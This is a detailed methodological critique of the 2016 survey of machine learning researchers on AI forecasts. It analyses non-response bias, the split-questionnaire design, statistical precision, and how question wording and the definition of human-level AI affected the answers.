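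The logo trials are only indirect evidence about the 2016 survey, because they took place six years later, when both organisations were better known. Still, they make it unlikely that the senders' reputation had a large effect on how many people replied in 2016. The vague invitation is a better safeguard against bias in who replied than the evidence from the trials.

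## Does a 21% response rate undermine the results?

The team contacted 1,634 people and counted 352 replies, a response rate of 21.5%, which Grace and colleagues give as 21%. The results therefore leave out the views of almost four in five of the people contacted.

The missing replies probably shift the HLMI forecasts by no more than a few years, as far as anyone can tell from the researchers' backgrounds. The answers about AI risk and safety research are less reliable, because the team could not tell whether researchers worried about AI risk were more likely to reply.

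### 352, 406 or 472 respondents?

The 2019 survey may help explain why the team's background data cover 406 respondents instead of 352. It included a second round of questions for people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reused the 2016 background data, and one of its analyses covers 472 people who had completed "some part" of the 2016 survey.

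The gaps in that data suggest that the 2016 team looked up 406 of the 472 people and not the other 66. The 2016 table lists no undergraduate region for 8.4% of the 406, or 34 people. Adding the 66 makes 100 people without a region, which is 21% of 472, the same share that Zhang and colleagues report as missing. The same calculation for gender gives 16%, which also matches. So the 406 were probably people who had at least begun the questionnaire, including 54 or more whom the paper left out of its main count.

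The paper doesn't explain who counted as one of the 352 respondents. Zhang and colleagues compare 727 answers to the question about the long-run effect of HLMI. Since 373 came from 2019, 354 must have come from 2016, which is close to 352. That question was in the third stage of the questionnaire, so perhaps the team counted the people who got about that far. If so, roughly a quarter of those who started the survey left before answering the first question that mentioned human extinction.

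Counting everyone who started the survey would raise the response rate to 29%, but it would also weaken the comparison with non-respondents. People who quit after seeing the topic would count as respondents, so the comparison would show who was willing to start the survey rather than who was willing to answer it.

### How wrong could the answers be?

The average opinion of everyone contacted is a weighted average of the respondents' opinion and the non-respondents' opinion, with the response rate as the respondents' weight. Subtracting it from the respondents' average gives the non-response bias:

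bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

For the 2016 survey, the first factor is 0.785. Nobody knows the second, because it depends on answers that people did not give.

Non-response could have biased the result on safety research, for example. Of the people who answered that question, 48% wanted society to give such research more priority. If only 30% of the non-respondents would have agreed, the bias would be 0.785 (the non-response rate) × 18, or about 14 percentage points, and the true figure would be about 34%.

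This kind of error does not shrink as a survey grows. Grace and colleagues report that 167 people answered the safety question in 2016, so the 48% has a sampling margin of error of about 8 points either way. Inviting ten times as many people would have cut that margin to between 2 and 3 points, but the 14 points of bias would have remained.

The true share of people surveyed who wanted more priority for safety research could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the non-respondents wanted it, to about 89%, if all of them did. These bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the people who did not reply. A median, such as the median date for HLMI, has no such bounds, because non-respondents outnumbered respondents by nearly four to one and their answers could in principle have put it anywhere.

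It is more useful to ask how much people's opinions would have to affect whether they replied. In the example with 30%, about 31% of the researchers who wanted more safety research replied, compared with 17% of everyone else, which makes supporters 1.8 times as likely to reply. Dividing the odds of support among respondents, 48 to 52, by this ratio gives the odds among everyone contacted. If supporters were twice as likely to reply, the true odds were 24 to 52, or 32% support.

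| How likely supporters of more safety research were to reply, compared with everyone else | True share wanting more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 48% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% |
| 2 times as likely | 32% |
| 3 times as likely | 24% |

Despite the low response rate, more of the researchers contacted probably wanted society to give safety research higher priority than wanted it to have lower priority. Nearly half of respondents wanted more, and only 12% wanted less. For the two groups to have been the same size among everyone contacted, people who wanted more would have to have been four times as likely to reply as people who wanted less, which is hard to believe because the invitation did not mention safety. The exact share who wanted more is much less certain. AI Impacts nevertheless wrote on its results page that "nearly half of researchers" wanted more safety research, although the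 evidence covered only those who answered.

### What the team learned about the people who did not reply

The team tried to measure nonresponse bias by searching academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar for the 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. They collected citation counts and career lengths in February 2017, about eight months after the survey closed.

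| | Respondents (406) | Non-respondents (399) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| In Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| In North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |
| In the Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.72 |
| Elsewhere | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.00 |
| Region not found | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.07 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.02 |
| Men | 91.9% | 84.2% | 0.001 |
| Gender not found | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.048 |
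| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean log of citations | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.001 |
| Mean years since starting a doctorate | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that a gap exists, but the gap may still be too small to matter in practice.

Grace and colleagues describe the differences between respondents and non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small. This is fair for region, where no difference exceeds four percentage points and all could easily be chance, but the other differences are larger than that description suggests. Non-respondents had about 65% more citations on average, and the gap is equally large on a logarithmic scale, so a few very highly cited researchers do not explain it. Non-respondents were also two and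 a half years further into their careers. Combined with the overall response rate, the gender figures imply that about 13% of women and 23% of men replied.

These gaps bias a forecast only if the traits involved are also related to what people forecast. The comparison of junior and senior researchers showed no detectable relation between HLMI dates and either citations or seniority. As a rough estimate from the paper's regression and test statistics, the expected time until HLMI would have been about 2% shorter if respondents had been as highly cited as the whole group, and about 2% longer if they had been as senior. Even at the edge of the margin of error for seniority, the change would be only about 8%, or three to four years on a 45-year forecast.

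Forecasts differed greatly depending on the region where people had studied, but respondents and non-respondents had studied in a similar mix of regions. This was lucky, because a large difference would have seriously distorted the overall forecast. People who had studied in Asia were slightly underrepresented, and adjusting for this would bring the forecast forward by a year or two.

So Grace and colleagues are right that they can rule out a large bias in the HLMI dates from the traits they measured. They concede that they cannot rule out bias from traits they did not measure, and this is an important limitation. If citation counts barely predict forecasts, a difference in citations between respondents and non-respondents adds little bias, but two groups with identical citation counts could still have very different forecasts.

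Two doctoral students could be at the same university, in the same year and equally cited, yet one finds the future of AI fascinating and a little frightening while the other thinks talk about it is silly. If only the first fills in the survey, the two still match on every row of the table. Interest and worry are the traits most likely to affect both the decision to reply and the answers, and no public profile lists them. The paper's regression also covers only HLMI dates, so it doesn't show whether even the measured traits were related to opinions about risk.

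The paper gives the shares of respondents in academia and industry but not the shares of non-respondents. The two later surveys that checked both found that academics were more likely to reply. In 2019, 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents. In 2023, the share of respondents who worked in industry was 61% of the share among non-respondents. Academics were probably overrepresented in the 2016 survey too. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between working in academia and predicted HLMI dates in 2019, but people at large companies may still differ on other questions.

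Even so, looking up non-respondents' backgrounds was good practice, and not every later round did it at the time. In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a forum post about the second round, one participant thought there was no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Another suggested collecting demographic information on non-respondents, as the 2016 team had done. The 2016 team could have done better still by e-mailing a single question about HLMI or safety research to the random sample of 399 non-respondents it already had. Some who had no time for the 12-minute survey might have answered.

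The paper's description of its sample became a little more modest over time. The first version, in 2017, described "a larger and more representative sample" of AI experts than in any earlier study. A later version calls it only a "large, representative sample". Dropping the comparison was sensible, since Müller and Bostrom's survey had a response rate of 31%, and 29% even among the most-cited authors. The 2016 survey's advantage over theirs was its sampling frame. But "representative" is still a strong word, because the share of women among respondents was about half that among non-respondents.

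### A test with people whose opinions were known

The 2019 follow-up offers a more direct test, although Zhang and colleagues did not present it as one. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 (24%) replied. Because the 2016 survey had also recorded the opinions of those who did not reply, we can check whether those who did had held unusual views.

The 2016 forecasts of people who replied again differed little, if at all, from those of the whole sample. For HLMI, 49 people gave usable answers in both years. In 2016 these people collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample, analysed in the same way. Part of this gap may come from region, because only 14% of those who replied again had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not.

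The result for worry is more interesting because public profiles don't show how worried people are. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's view of the long-run effect of HLMI from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The 68 people who answered this question both times averaged 0.48 in 2016, compared with 0.52 for all 2016 respondents. People who expected AI to go badly were apparently about as willing as others to answer a second survey.

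This is the best evidence that opinions about AI had little effect on who replied, but it has a serious limitation. Everyone in the test had already answered one survey about the future of AI, so it excluded people who would never answer such a survey. The sample is also small. The score of 0.48 has a margin of error of about 0.17 in either direction, so a moderate difference is still possible.

The new people surveyed in 2019, who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, provide another check. Their forecast for HLMI was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Among both the new people and those contacted again, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016. This difference may have nothing to do with who replied, since most people in 2019 got an easier definition of HLMI, and a few people choosing a different round number can shift the median that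 much. A similar share of people ignored both surveys, so comparing them would not reveal any bias common to both. Still, the comparison suggests that answers about dates were more stable than answers about risk.

### Is 21% unusually low?

A 21% response rate is fairly normal for a survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts contrasts its surveys with one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which had about 50% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey but a response rate of only 4%.

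| Survey | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| 2016 survey | 352 | 21.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,250 | 4% |

The rates are not quite comparable. The 2023 figure excludes addresses that did not work. Including them, as the 2016 figure may do, would lower it to 14%. In 2019, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions. After a few other exclusions, 296 people remained, so only 11% of those contacted contributed to the main forecasts.

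Grace and colleagues also cite a 2003 white paper by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys. Larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This helps explain the 15% rate in 2023, when the list had about 20,000 names, but not the 21% rate in 2016, when it had 1,634. The 2016 rate was slightly below Hamilton's median. However, the white paper was 13 years old by then and covered online surveys in general, so it is only a rough guide to response rates among academics.

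A normal response rate isn't necessarily a good one, so the better defence is that response rates are poor predictors of bias. Methodologists who have compared many surveys generally find only a weak link between the two, and bias often varies more between questions in the same survey than between surveys. The formula helps explain why. With the same 18-point gap in opinion, a response rate of 60% would produce a bias of 7 points, 21.5% would produce 14 points, and 4% would produce 17 points. So once the rate is low, a further fall adds little bias if the gap stays the same. But the gap can be anything from zero upwards, and it may change with the response rate. A survey that reached 60% by appealing to enthusiasts could easily be more biased than one that reached 20% with a plain e-mail and a payment.

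Müller and Bostrom had told the people they invited that their questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered. That was a good way to encourage replies, but it is too strict as a standard. Replies from a fifth of the people invited are plenty if those who reply are a fair cross-section of the whole group.

### The critics and the replies

The most forceful published criticism of the series on this point is about the 2023 round, and comes from a comment that a user called lilly left under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on 6 January 2024. Lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey but would have answered it differently from those who did. People who already knew AI Impacts' earlier surveys may also have been more likely to reply. According to lilly, the consensus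 is that response rates below about 70% raise concerns, and leading medical journals ask for more than 60% or 65%. Lilly therefore did not think the survey should change anyone's mind much about how worried AI researchers are.

Part of this applies to 2016 as well. A rate of 21.5% is far below the medical journals' thresholds, and the 2016 team had no more access to non-respondents' opinions than the 2023 team did. But there was no earlier AI Impacts survey for researchers to recognise, and journals use those thresholds to screen papers, not to measure bias. For the claim that many researchers are unconcerned, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, whose acquaintances are not a random sample either.

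Another commenter in the same discussion asked how large the bias was supposed to be. In 2023, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. For the true figure to be about 20%, worried researchers would have to have been about three times as likely to reply as the others. The commenter found this implausible, because demographic groups in 2023 differed by a factor of at most about 1.5. A difference of that size would put the true figure at perhaps 30% or 50%.

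This is the right way to frame the problem, but the 2016 numbers are slightly less reassuring. Men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to reply that year, although the estimate rests on only about 22 women among the respondents. If gender could make that much difference, interest in AI's future might too. If supporters of more safety research were 1.8 times as likely to reply as everyone else, 48% support among respondents would correspond to about 34% among all the researchers invited.

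Grace's replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* are mostly about the risk of human extinction and mostly rest on data from 2023. The reply most relevant to the 2016 survey is that the invitation gave people little information for deciding whether to respond. This applies even more strongly to 2016, when the e-mail didn't mention the survey's topic.

Her argument about people dropping out does not apply to the 2016 survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts reasons that if questions about extinction put many people off, more people would have left when they reached them. But in 2022 only 73% of respondents finished. The question about the long-run effect of HLMI got answers from 97% of respondents in 2023 but only 76% in 2022, and the 2016 counts imply about 75% of the people who started.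 Many of those who left may have done so simply because estimating probabilities is tedious, but a much larger share of respondents in 2016 than in 2023 could have left for reasons connected with their opinions.

Grace also argues that members of the AI safety community made up too small a share of respondents to matter. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on that share. The published 2016 results include only a similar question about when HLMI would arrive, to which 8% gave the strongest answer. Even if all of that 8% wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the overall share who wanted it from 48% to about 43%, so they could not have produced the result on their own. But another 31% said they had thought about the timing "a lot", and nobody knows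 whether such people were equally common among those who did not reply.

Her strongest reply is that in 2023, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. People who have hardly considered an issue are unlikely to answer a survey because of it, so this comparison addresses interest directly, which the demographic comparison could not do. The 2016 data would allow a similar check, since a third of respondents had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, but the published results do not include one.

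Even in 2023, though, the median of 5% is more fragile than Grace suggests. On the question about the long-run effect of HLMI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If those people were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true median would fall below 5%. But the broader finding that far more than a fringe of researchers hold this view would survive, because even at 1.5 times, about 48% would put the chance at 5% or more.

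Some people refuse to take part because they object to the survey itself. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers out of tens of thousands of invitations are weak evidence, and Grace doubts that as many as 10% of non-respondents have motives of this kind. The problem was probably even smaller in 2016, when the series had no earlier results to object to.

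Finally, Grace points out that some of the response bias made the results less alarming, contrary to what her critics suggest. In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI sooner, but their underrepresentation was small enough to be chance, and the 2016 paper does not break down opinions about risk by region.

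Non-response also distorts comparisons within a survey less than its overall figures, as the second commenter noted. If people who like thinking about AI were more willing to reply, every milestone could look closer than researchers in general believed, but the order of the milestones could stay much the same. Non-response affects comparisons between different wordings of a question even less, because the software assigned the wordings at random after people had decided to take part.

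## How were questions shared out among respondents?

Each respondent received a random selection of questions, which usually required about 35 answers and took roughly 12 minutes. The complete 2016 questionnaire required about 150 answers, even counting each forecasting question in only one of its two answer formats, and would have taken most of an hour. The 32 milestones accounted for 96 of those answers because each one needed three numbers.

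### The seven steps

At step 1, most people got the direct question about HLMI, which required three numbers. The others got a longer series that required 19 answers and began with occupations. They estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, estimated when that would happen, and finally answered the question about full automation of labor.

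Step 2 was about an intelligence explosion. It repeated the definition of HLMI, which respondents who had been asked about occupations had not yet seen. One question asked for the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Another asked for the chance that there would be machines vastly better than humans at all professions within the same periods. A third asked for the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

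Step 3 had one question, about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

At step 4 the questionnaire branched three ways:

- Some people estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of some input. The five inputs were researchers, cheaper hardware, training data, funding and better algorithms, and each person got three of them.
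- Others named the area of AI they had worked in longest. They estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered since they started, and whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of that time.
- The rest judged how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI dates, and how far people's fears about AI came from misunderstanding the research.

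At step 5, each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones. At step 6, respondents either read Russell's argument and judged how important, valuable and difficult the problem was, or answered one question about how much priority society should give to safety research. Step 7 covered their background.

The software also gave each person a random number, apparently between 1 and 100, and used it to choose who got optional comment boxes. At most steps, about a tenth of people got a box asking how they had interpreted the questions, and another tenth got one asking which considerations had mattered. Most steps used different ranges of the same number, so few people would have had more than two boxes.

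### Which rules are documented

AI Impacts warns that its printout of the questionnaire contains only part of the randomisation logic. Some of the rules below therefore come from the published accounts of the survey, and others are inferred from page labels and the number of answers.

| Step | What a respondent got | Basis for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HLMI or occupations | Documented that most got HLMI; exact odds unpublished |
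| 2 | Questions on an intelligence explosion | Unclear whether everyone got all three |
| 3 | Long-run effect of HLMI | Inferred that everyone got it |
| 4 | Inputs, own research area, or disagreements | One block of three inferred; three of five inputs documented |
| 5 | Four of 32 milestones | Documented |
| 6 | Russell's argument or safety research | Inferred |
| 7 | Background | Inferred that everyone got it |

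The inferences are mostly safe. Three different blocks in the printout are labeled "4 of 7" and two are labeled "6 of 7", which would make no sense if everyone saw them all. The answer counts also fit. AI Impacts reports 333 answers to the input questions, which is what 111 people would give at three each, and 118 people answered the question about misunderstandings. Both 111 and 118 are about a third of the total, and the 167 answers on safety research are close to half. Grace counts 355 answers on the long-run effect of HLMI, so that question must have gone to everyone who reached that point in the survey.

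Step 2 is the least clear. AI Impacts calculated correlations between answers in this step "among people who received both of a pair of questions", which suggests that some people received only one of the pair.

The odds at step 1 are also uncertain. The HLMI question has 259 usable answers, but there is no published count of people who took the occupations route. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues received 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation, a split of about 69 to 31. If the odds were similar in 2016, more than 100 people would have answered the questions on occupations.

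In the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts, the draw at one stage did not affect later draws, except that people kept the same answer format throughout. The 2016 survey probably worked the same way. The printout does not show whether it did. Grace and colleagues promised in 2017 to share the survey software's file, which would settle the question.

If the draws were independent, the software could have produced about 3.5 million different questionnaires, not counting any draw at step 2. Probably no two of the 352 respondents answered the same one.

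### Why split a questionnaire?

Survey methodologists call this a split questionnaire, and the idea is much older than the 2016 survey. The slides *Split Questionnaire Designs* trace one origin of the idea to market research, where people started leaving blanks or choosing neutral options after a few items on a long list. American school testing uses a similar design because no pupil can take a test in every subject area.

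The 2016 survey used both of the main ways to split a questionnaire. *Split questionnaire design literature review*, from the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics (NCSES), describes them as matrix sampling, which gives each person a random sample of items, and split questionnaire design in the strict sense, which restricts which items can go to whom. The survey used matrix sampling for the milestones and fixed blocks for the alternatives at steps 4 and 6. Designers sometimes add a core that everyone answers. *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter*, from the German social science institute GESIS, reports that the European Values Study did this. In 2016 the core was little more than the long-run question and the background questions.

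A shorter questionnaire can reduce measurement error as well as help more people finish. Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, used data from an online experiment in which 732 people answered six questions about diet and exercise. Respondents were randomly assigned to see these questions about 3 minutes or about 10 minutes into the survey. The later placement changed the average answer by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. For eating fruit, the average fell from 4.20 to 3.46.

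The later answers were probably worse. Diet and exercise should help predict body mass index, and early answers about them explained 25% of the variation in it, compared with 17% for late answers.

Peytchev and Peytcheva then simulated a split questionnaire by deleting a random third of the early answers and filling the gaps with statistical estimates. The average error in the six means was only 0.06 points, far less than the late placement had caused. But splitting did much less to protect the relationships between answers. The answers now explained just 18% of the variation in body mass index, hardly more than in the long version.

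These respondents were ordinary internet users in 2004, so the size of the effect may not be the same for machine learning researchers. The result still somewhat supports the 2016 design, since a version four times as long would have put many questions far beyond the ten-minute mark. It is also a reason for some caution about the safety questions, which came near the end of even the short version.

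### Unasked questions and skipped questions

Leaving most people out of a question does not bias the results if they are left out at random. Suppose the software shows a milestone to 37 people out of 300. Those 37 may happen to be more optimistic than the rest, but another draw would be as likely to err the other way. Averaged over all possible draws, the result is the same as if all 300 had answered. Chance still causes error in any single draw, but that error shrinks as more people see the question.

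A question can give an unbiased result even if 90% of respondents never see it. Skipping, however, can bias the result because respondents choose whether to answer. If 10% of the people who see a question skip it, and they would have said yes 20 percentage points less often than the others, the result is 2 points too high.

The question about misunderstandings has both kinds of blank. Of the 118 people who answered it, 74 went on to describe the misunderstandings they considered most important, and 44 left the box empty. More than 200 other respondents have no answer because they took a different branch at step 4. Their blanks are harmless, but the 44 are more of a concern because people with strong views about what the public gets wrong were probably more willing to write something.

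Readers can badly misjudge a result if they confuse people who were not asked a question with people who skipped it. In 2016, about 80 respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, which is 48% of the 167 people who answered the question. Dividing by all 352 respondents instead gives 23%, which treats people who were not asked as if they had declined to answer or did not want more priority.

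In the 2023 round, only 655 of the 2,778 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar within a hundred years, because the software gave most of the others one of two similar questions. In total, 2,637 respondents (95%) answered one of the three versions. Grace has had to correct the same mistake about this round, that three quarters of respondents had declined to answer.

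Random assignment controls who sees a question, but not who answers it. About a quarter of those who started the 2016 survey left before answering step 3. At step 1, the occupations route required six times as many answers as the HLMI route. If impatient people quit the occupations route but stayed on the HLMI route, the two groups no longer matched by the end of that step. The published results do not show how many people left each route. However, these departures are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation, unless people's patience was very closely tied to their forecasts.

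Some of the gaps in the milestone data are also real losses. The 32 milestones received 1,200 answers in total, or four each from 300 people, although 355 had answered at step 3. The rest may have left the survey, skipped the milestones or given unusable answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded about 8% of the answers to their forecasting questions because they were incomplete, lacked a required number, or gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one.

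### The cost in precision

For a percentage near 50%, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many respondents.

| Question | People who answered | 95% margin near one half |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI | 355 | ±5 points |
| HLMI, asked directly | 259 | ±6 |
| Priority of safety research | 167 | ±8 |
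| Fears due to misunderstandings | 118 | ±9 |
| One input to progress | 59 to 71 | ±12 to 13 |
| Typical milestone | 37 | ±16 |
| StarCraft milestone | 24 | ±20 |
| Typical milestone, one answer format | About 19 | ±22 |

These margins cover only the luck of the draw, so any bias from people who ignored the invitation comes on top.

Medians also have margins of error. With 37 answers sorted from lowest to highest, the median of a very large sample could easily fall anywhere between the 13th and the 25th. Those two answers can be many years apart when people disagree as widely as these researchers did.

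Small groups can also be unrepresentative of the respondents as a whole. About 31% of respondents had studied in Asia, but in a random group of 37 the share could easily range from 16% to 46%. If the large regional difference in HLMI forecasts extended to the milestones, some milestones would look nearer or further away because of who was asked about them.

The count of 20 milestones expected within ten years is also imprecise. In Grace and colleagues' table, two of the 20 have a forecast of exactly 10 years, and 11 milestones have forecasts between 9 and 12 years. Between 28 and 47 people answered for each of those 11. If the same respondents had been randomly assigned different milestones, the total could easily have been 17 or 23. The finding that researchers expected many of these tasks fairly soon is much more reliable than the exact count.

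In the paper's timeline of milestones, each bar shows how unsure the respondents were about a milestone's date. According to the caption, the bars do not show how precisely the survey measured those opinions.

The number of respondents also varied by milestone. Fifty-two people considered the task of working out the physical laws of a virtual world, more than twice as many as considered StarCraft. Assigning four milestones at random to each of 300 people would produce about this much variation. The team could have set the software to keep the numbers even, which would have given StarCraft about as many answers as the other milestones without extra work for anyone.

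Cutting the list from 32 milestones to ten would have helped more, because each would have had about 120 answers and a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The team chose to cover many tasks, which was reasonable when few people had forecast them before, but no milestone got a precise estimate as a result. The 2023 survey also gave each respondent four tasks but had far more respondents, so each task got about 250 estimates.

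### Questions that few people saw together

Each respondent was asked about four of the 32 milestones, so the chance of getting any particular two was 4/32 × 3/31, or about 1.2%. That comes to about four people for each pair, half of whom would have answered in each format. This is too few to tell whether people who expected AI to win at poker soon also expected it to write a bestseller soon.

The questions about inputs to progress are a little better for comparing answers. Anyone who reached that block had a 30% chance of being asked about any particular pair of inputs, so about 33 people saw each pair. That is enough to detect a strong correlation but not a weak one.

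Some pairs of questions had no respondents in common. If the alternatives at step 1 excluded each other, no respondent dated both HLMI and full automation of labor, so nobody had to notice or explain the apparent contradiction between the two forecasts. Likewise, nobody seems to have answered both sets of questions at step 6, so the data cannot show whether people who found Russell's argument important also wanted more safety research. One advantage of this separation is that reading the argument could not influence the answers about priorities.

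According to Peytchev and Peytcheva, every pair of questions should ideally appear together in at least one version of a split questionnaire. Otherwise, estimating how the answers to two questions are related requires assumptions. The 2016 design did not meet this standard, but this did not harm results about single questions, which make up most of what the team published.

Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones would provide evidence about "the reliability of individual experts" once the dates had passed, but each respondent forecast only four, which is far too few to judge a person. Suppose each forecast is either right or wrong. Someone tossing a coin has a 31% chance of getting at least three of four right, and someone who is right 70% of the time has a 65% chance, so a good record would be only weak evidence of skill. The milestones can test the respondents as a group, but identifying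 the best forecasters would have required giving each person many more of the same tasks.

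## Why were the same questions asked in different wordings?

The 2016 team expected the phrasing of its questions to affect the forecasts, so it wrote several versions and used software to assign one to each person. With only one version, the team would have had one date for human-level AI and could not have told how much the phrasing had affected it. AI Impacts says the aim was to reduce "noise from unknown framing biases".

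The team had already seen wording affect answers before the survey opened. Grace and colleagues interviewed machine learning researchers, consulted all the earlier surveys of AI experts and then ran pilot studies. At least one pilot used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. For most events, the workers gave later forecasts when asked for the chance of the event by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it would have a certain chance. A pilot like this can show that two versions of a question produce different answers, though it is weak evidence of what AI researchers believe, because Mechanical Turk workers are mostly not AI researchers. The team kept both versions.

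### A stricter definition of human-level AI

Grace and colleagues wanted "high-level machine intelligence" to mean what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI", not systems that do one narrow thing. They started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it harder to meet. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave first-time respondents a definition that was easier to meet.

| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2016 survey | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
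|---|---|---|---|
| How much work machines can do | Most human professions | Every task | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| How well | At least as well as a typical human | Better than human workers | Better than the median human paid to do the task |
| At what cost | Not mentioned | More cheaply than human workers | Not mentioned |

The change from "most" to "every" probably has the largest effect, because it makes the date depend on the hardest task. Someone who expected machines to manage most professions by 2040, but to struggle with a few tasks until 2100, would have answered 2040 under the old definition and 2100 under the new one. The condition about cost can delay the date further, since a machine that performs surgery as well as a surgeon but costs ten times as much does not count.

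The old definition was also ambiguous, since "most" could refer to most professions or to the professions in which most people work. A large share of workers have one of a few common jobs, so machines could meet one standard long before the other. One expert wrote to Müller and Bostrom that it was impossible to say what a "typical human" is. The 2016 definition avoids both problems but doesn't specify whether machines have to beat ordinary workers or the best ones. Zhang and colleagues resolved this by specifying the median paid worker.

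The 2019 survey gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters, because people who had also taken part in 2016 saw the 2016 definition again, while new respondents saw the easier one. The returning group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2076, compared with 2060 for the new respondents. An easier definition would be expected to produce an earlier date, as it did here, but the returning group was small, and respondents were not randomly assigned to the two definitions.

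### Extrapolating from one research area

Besides the direct question about HLMI and the series on occupations, the questionnaire had a third route to a date for human-level AI. It came from the economist Robin Hanson and did not ask for a forecast at all. The team could calculate a date from the questions about progress in each respondent's own research area. If progress continues at the same rate, the remaining time is:

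years left = years worked × (1 − fraction covered) ÷ fraction covered

Someone who had worked in an area for six years and thought it had covered 20% of the distance to its goal would have 6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 24 years left. When the fraction is small, a slight change in it changes the result a lot. The same person would have 54 years left at 10% and 114 years left at 5%. Few people can tell whether their field has come 5% or 10% of the way to a goal that nobody has reached.

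The method also has two opposing biases. It assumes a constant rate of progress, but 67% of the 2016 respondents to the question about pace said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10% said it had been faster in the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, the calculated dates are too late. But each answer covers one area, while HLMI requires machines to do everything, so a typical area should reach human level before HLMI arrives. This makes the calculated dates too early as estimates for HLMI.

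Hanson had found that this approach suggested much later dates than asking people directly. AI Impacts published the 2016 results as a graph of individual dates. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labor. The 19-year median is much closer to the HLMI forecast, but it supports that forecast only weakly because each date covers a single area.

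### Two random splits

The HLMI question and the series on occupations each had two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people gave a number of years for each of three probabilities. In the fixed-years framing, they gave a probability for each of three dates. AI Impacts reproduces the four resulting versions in its printout of the questionnaire.

| | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
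|---|---|---|
| HLMI | How many years until you expect a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing? | How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years? |
| Full automation of labor | In how many years do you expect it, with a small (10%), even (50%) and high (90%) chance? | How likely is it to happen within the next 10, 20 and 50 years? |

The paper gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, which does not match either question.

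Each respondent would give some answer to every version of a question, but the survey records the answer to only one. Because the software assigned the versions at random, the survey can still measure the average effect of wording, though not the effect on any single person.

The large gap between the forecasts of researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America is harder to interpret. Where they studied was not randomly assigned, and the two groups may also differ in age, research area and other ways, so the survey can't show why their forecasts differ.

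Random assignment can show that two versions of a question produce different answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. If the versions differ in several ways, it shows only the combined effect of those differences.

### Years or chances

The two question formats for HLMI are nearly identical except for the form of the answer. People who answered in years gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while people who answered in probabilities put that chance at 30%.

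These medians are directly comparable. If half of a group expects HLMI to reach a 50% chance within 40 years, then half must think the chance at 40 years is at least 50%. So if the format had made no difference, the second group's median should have been about 50%. The comparison is this exact only because the typo that put 40 years in the HLMI question instead of 50 happened to match the other group's median.

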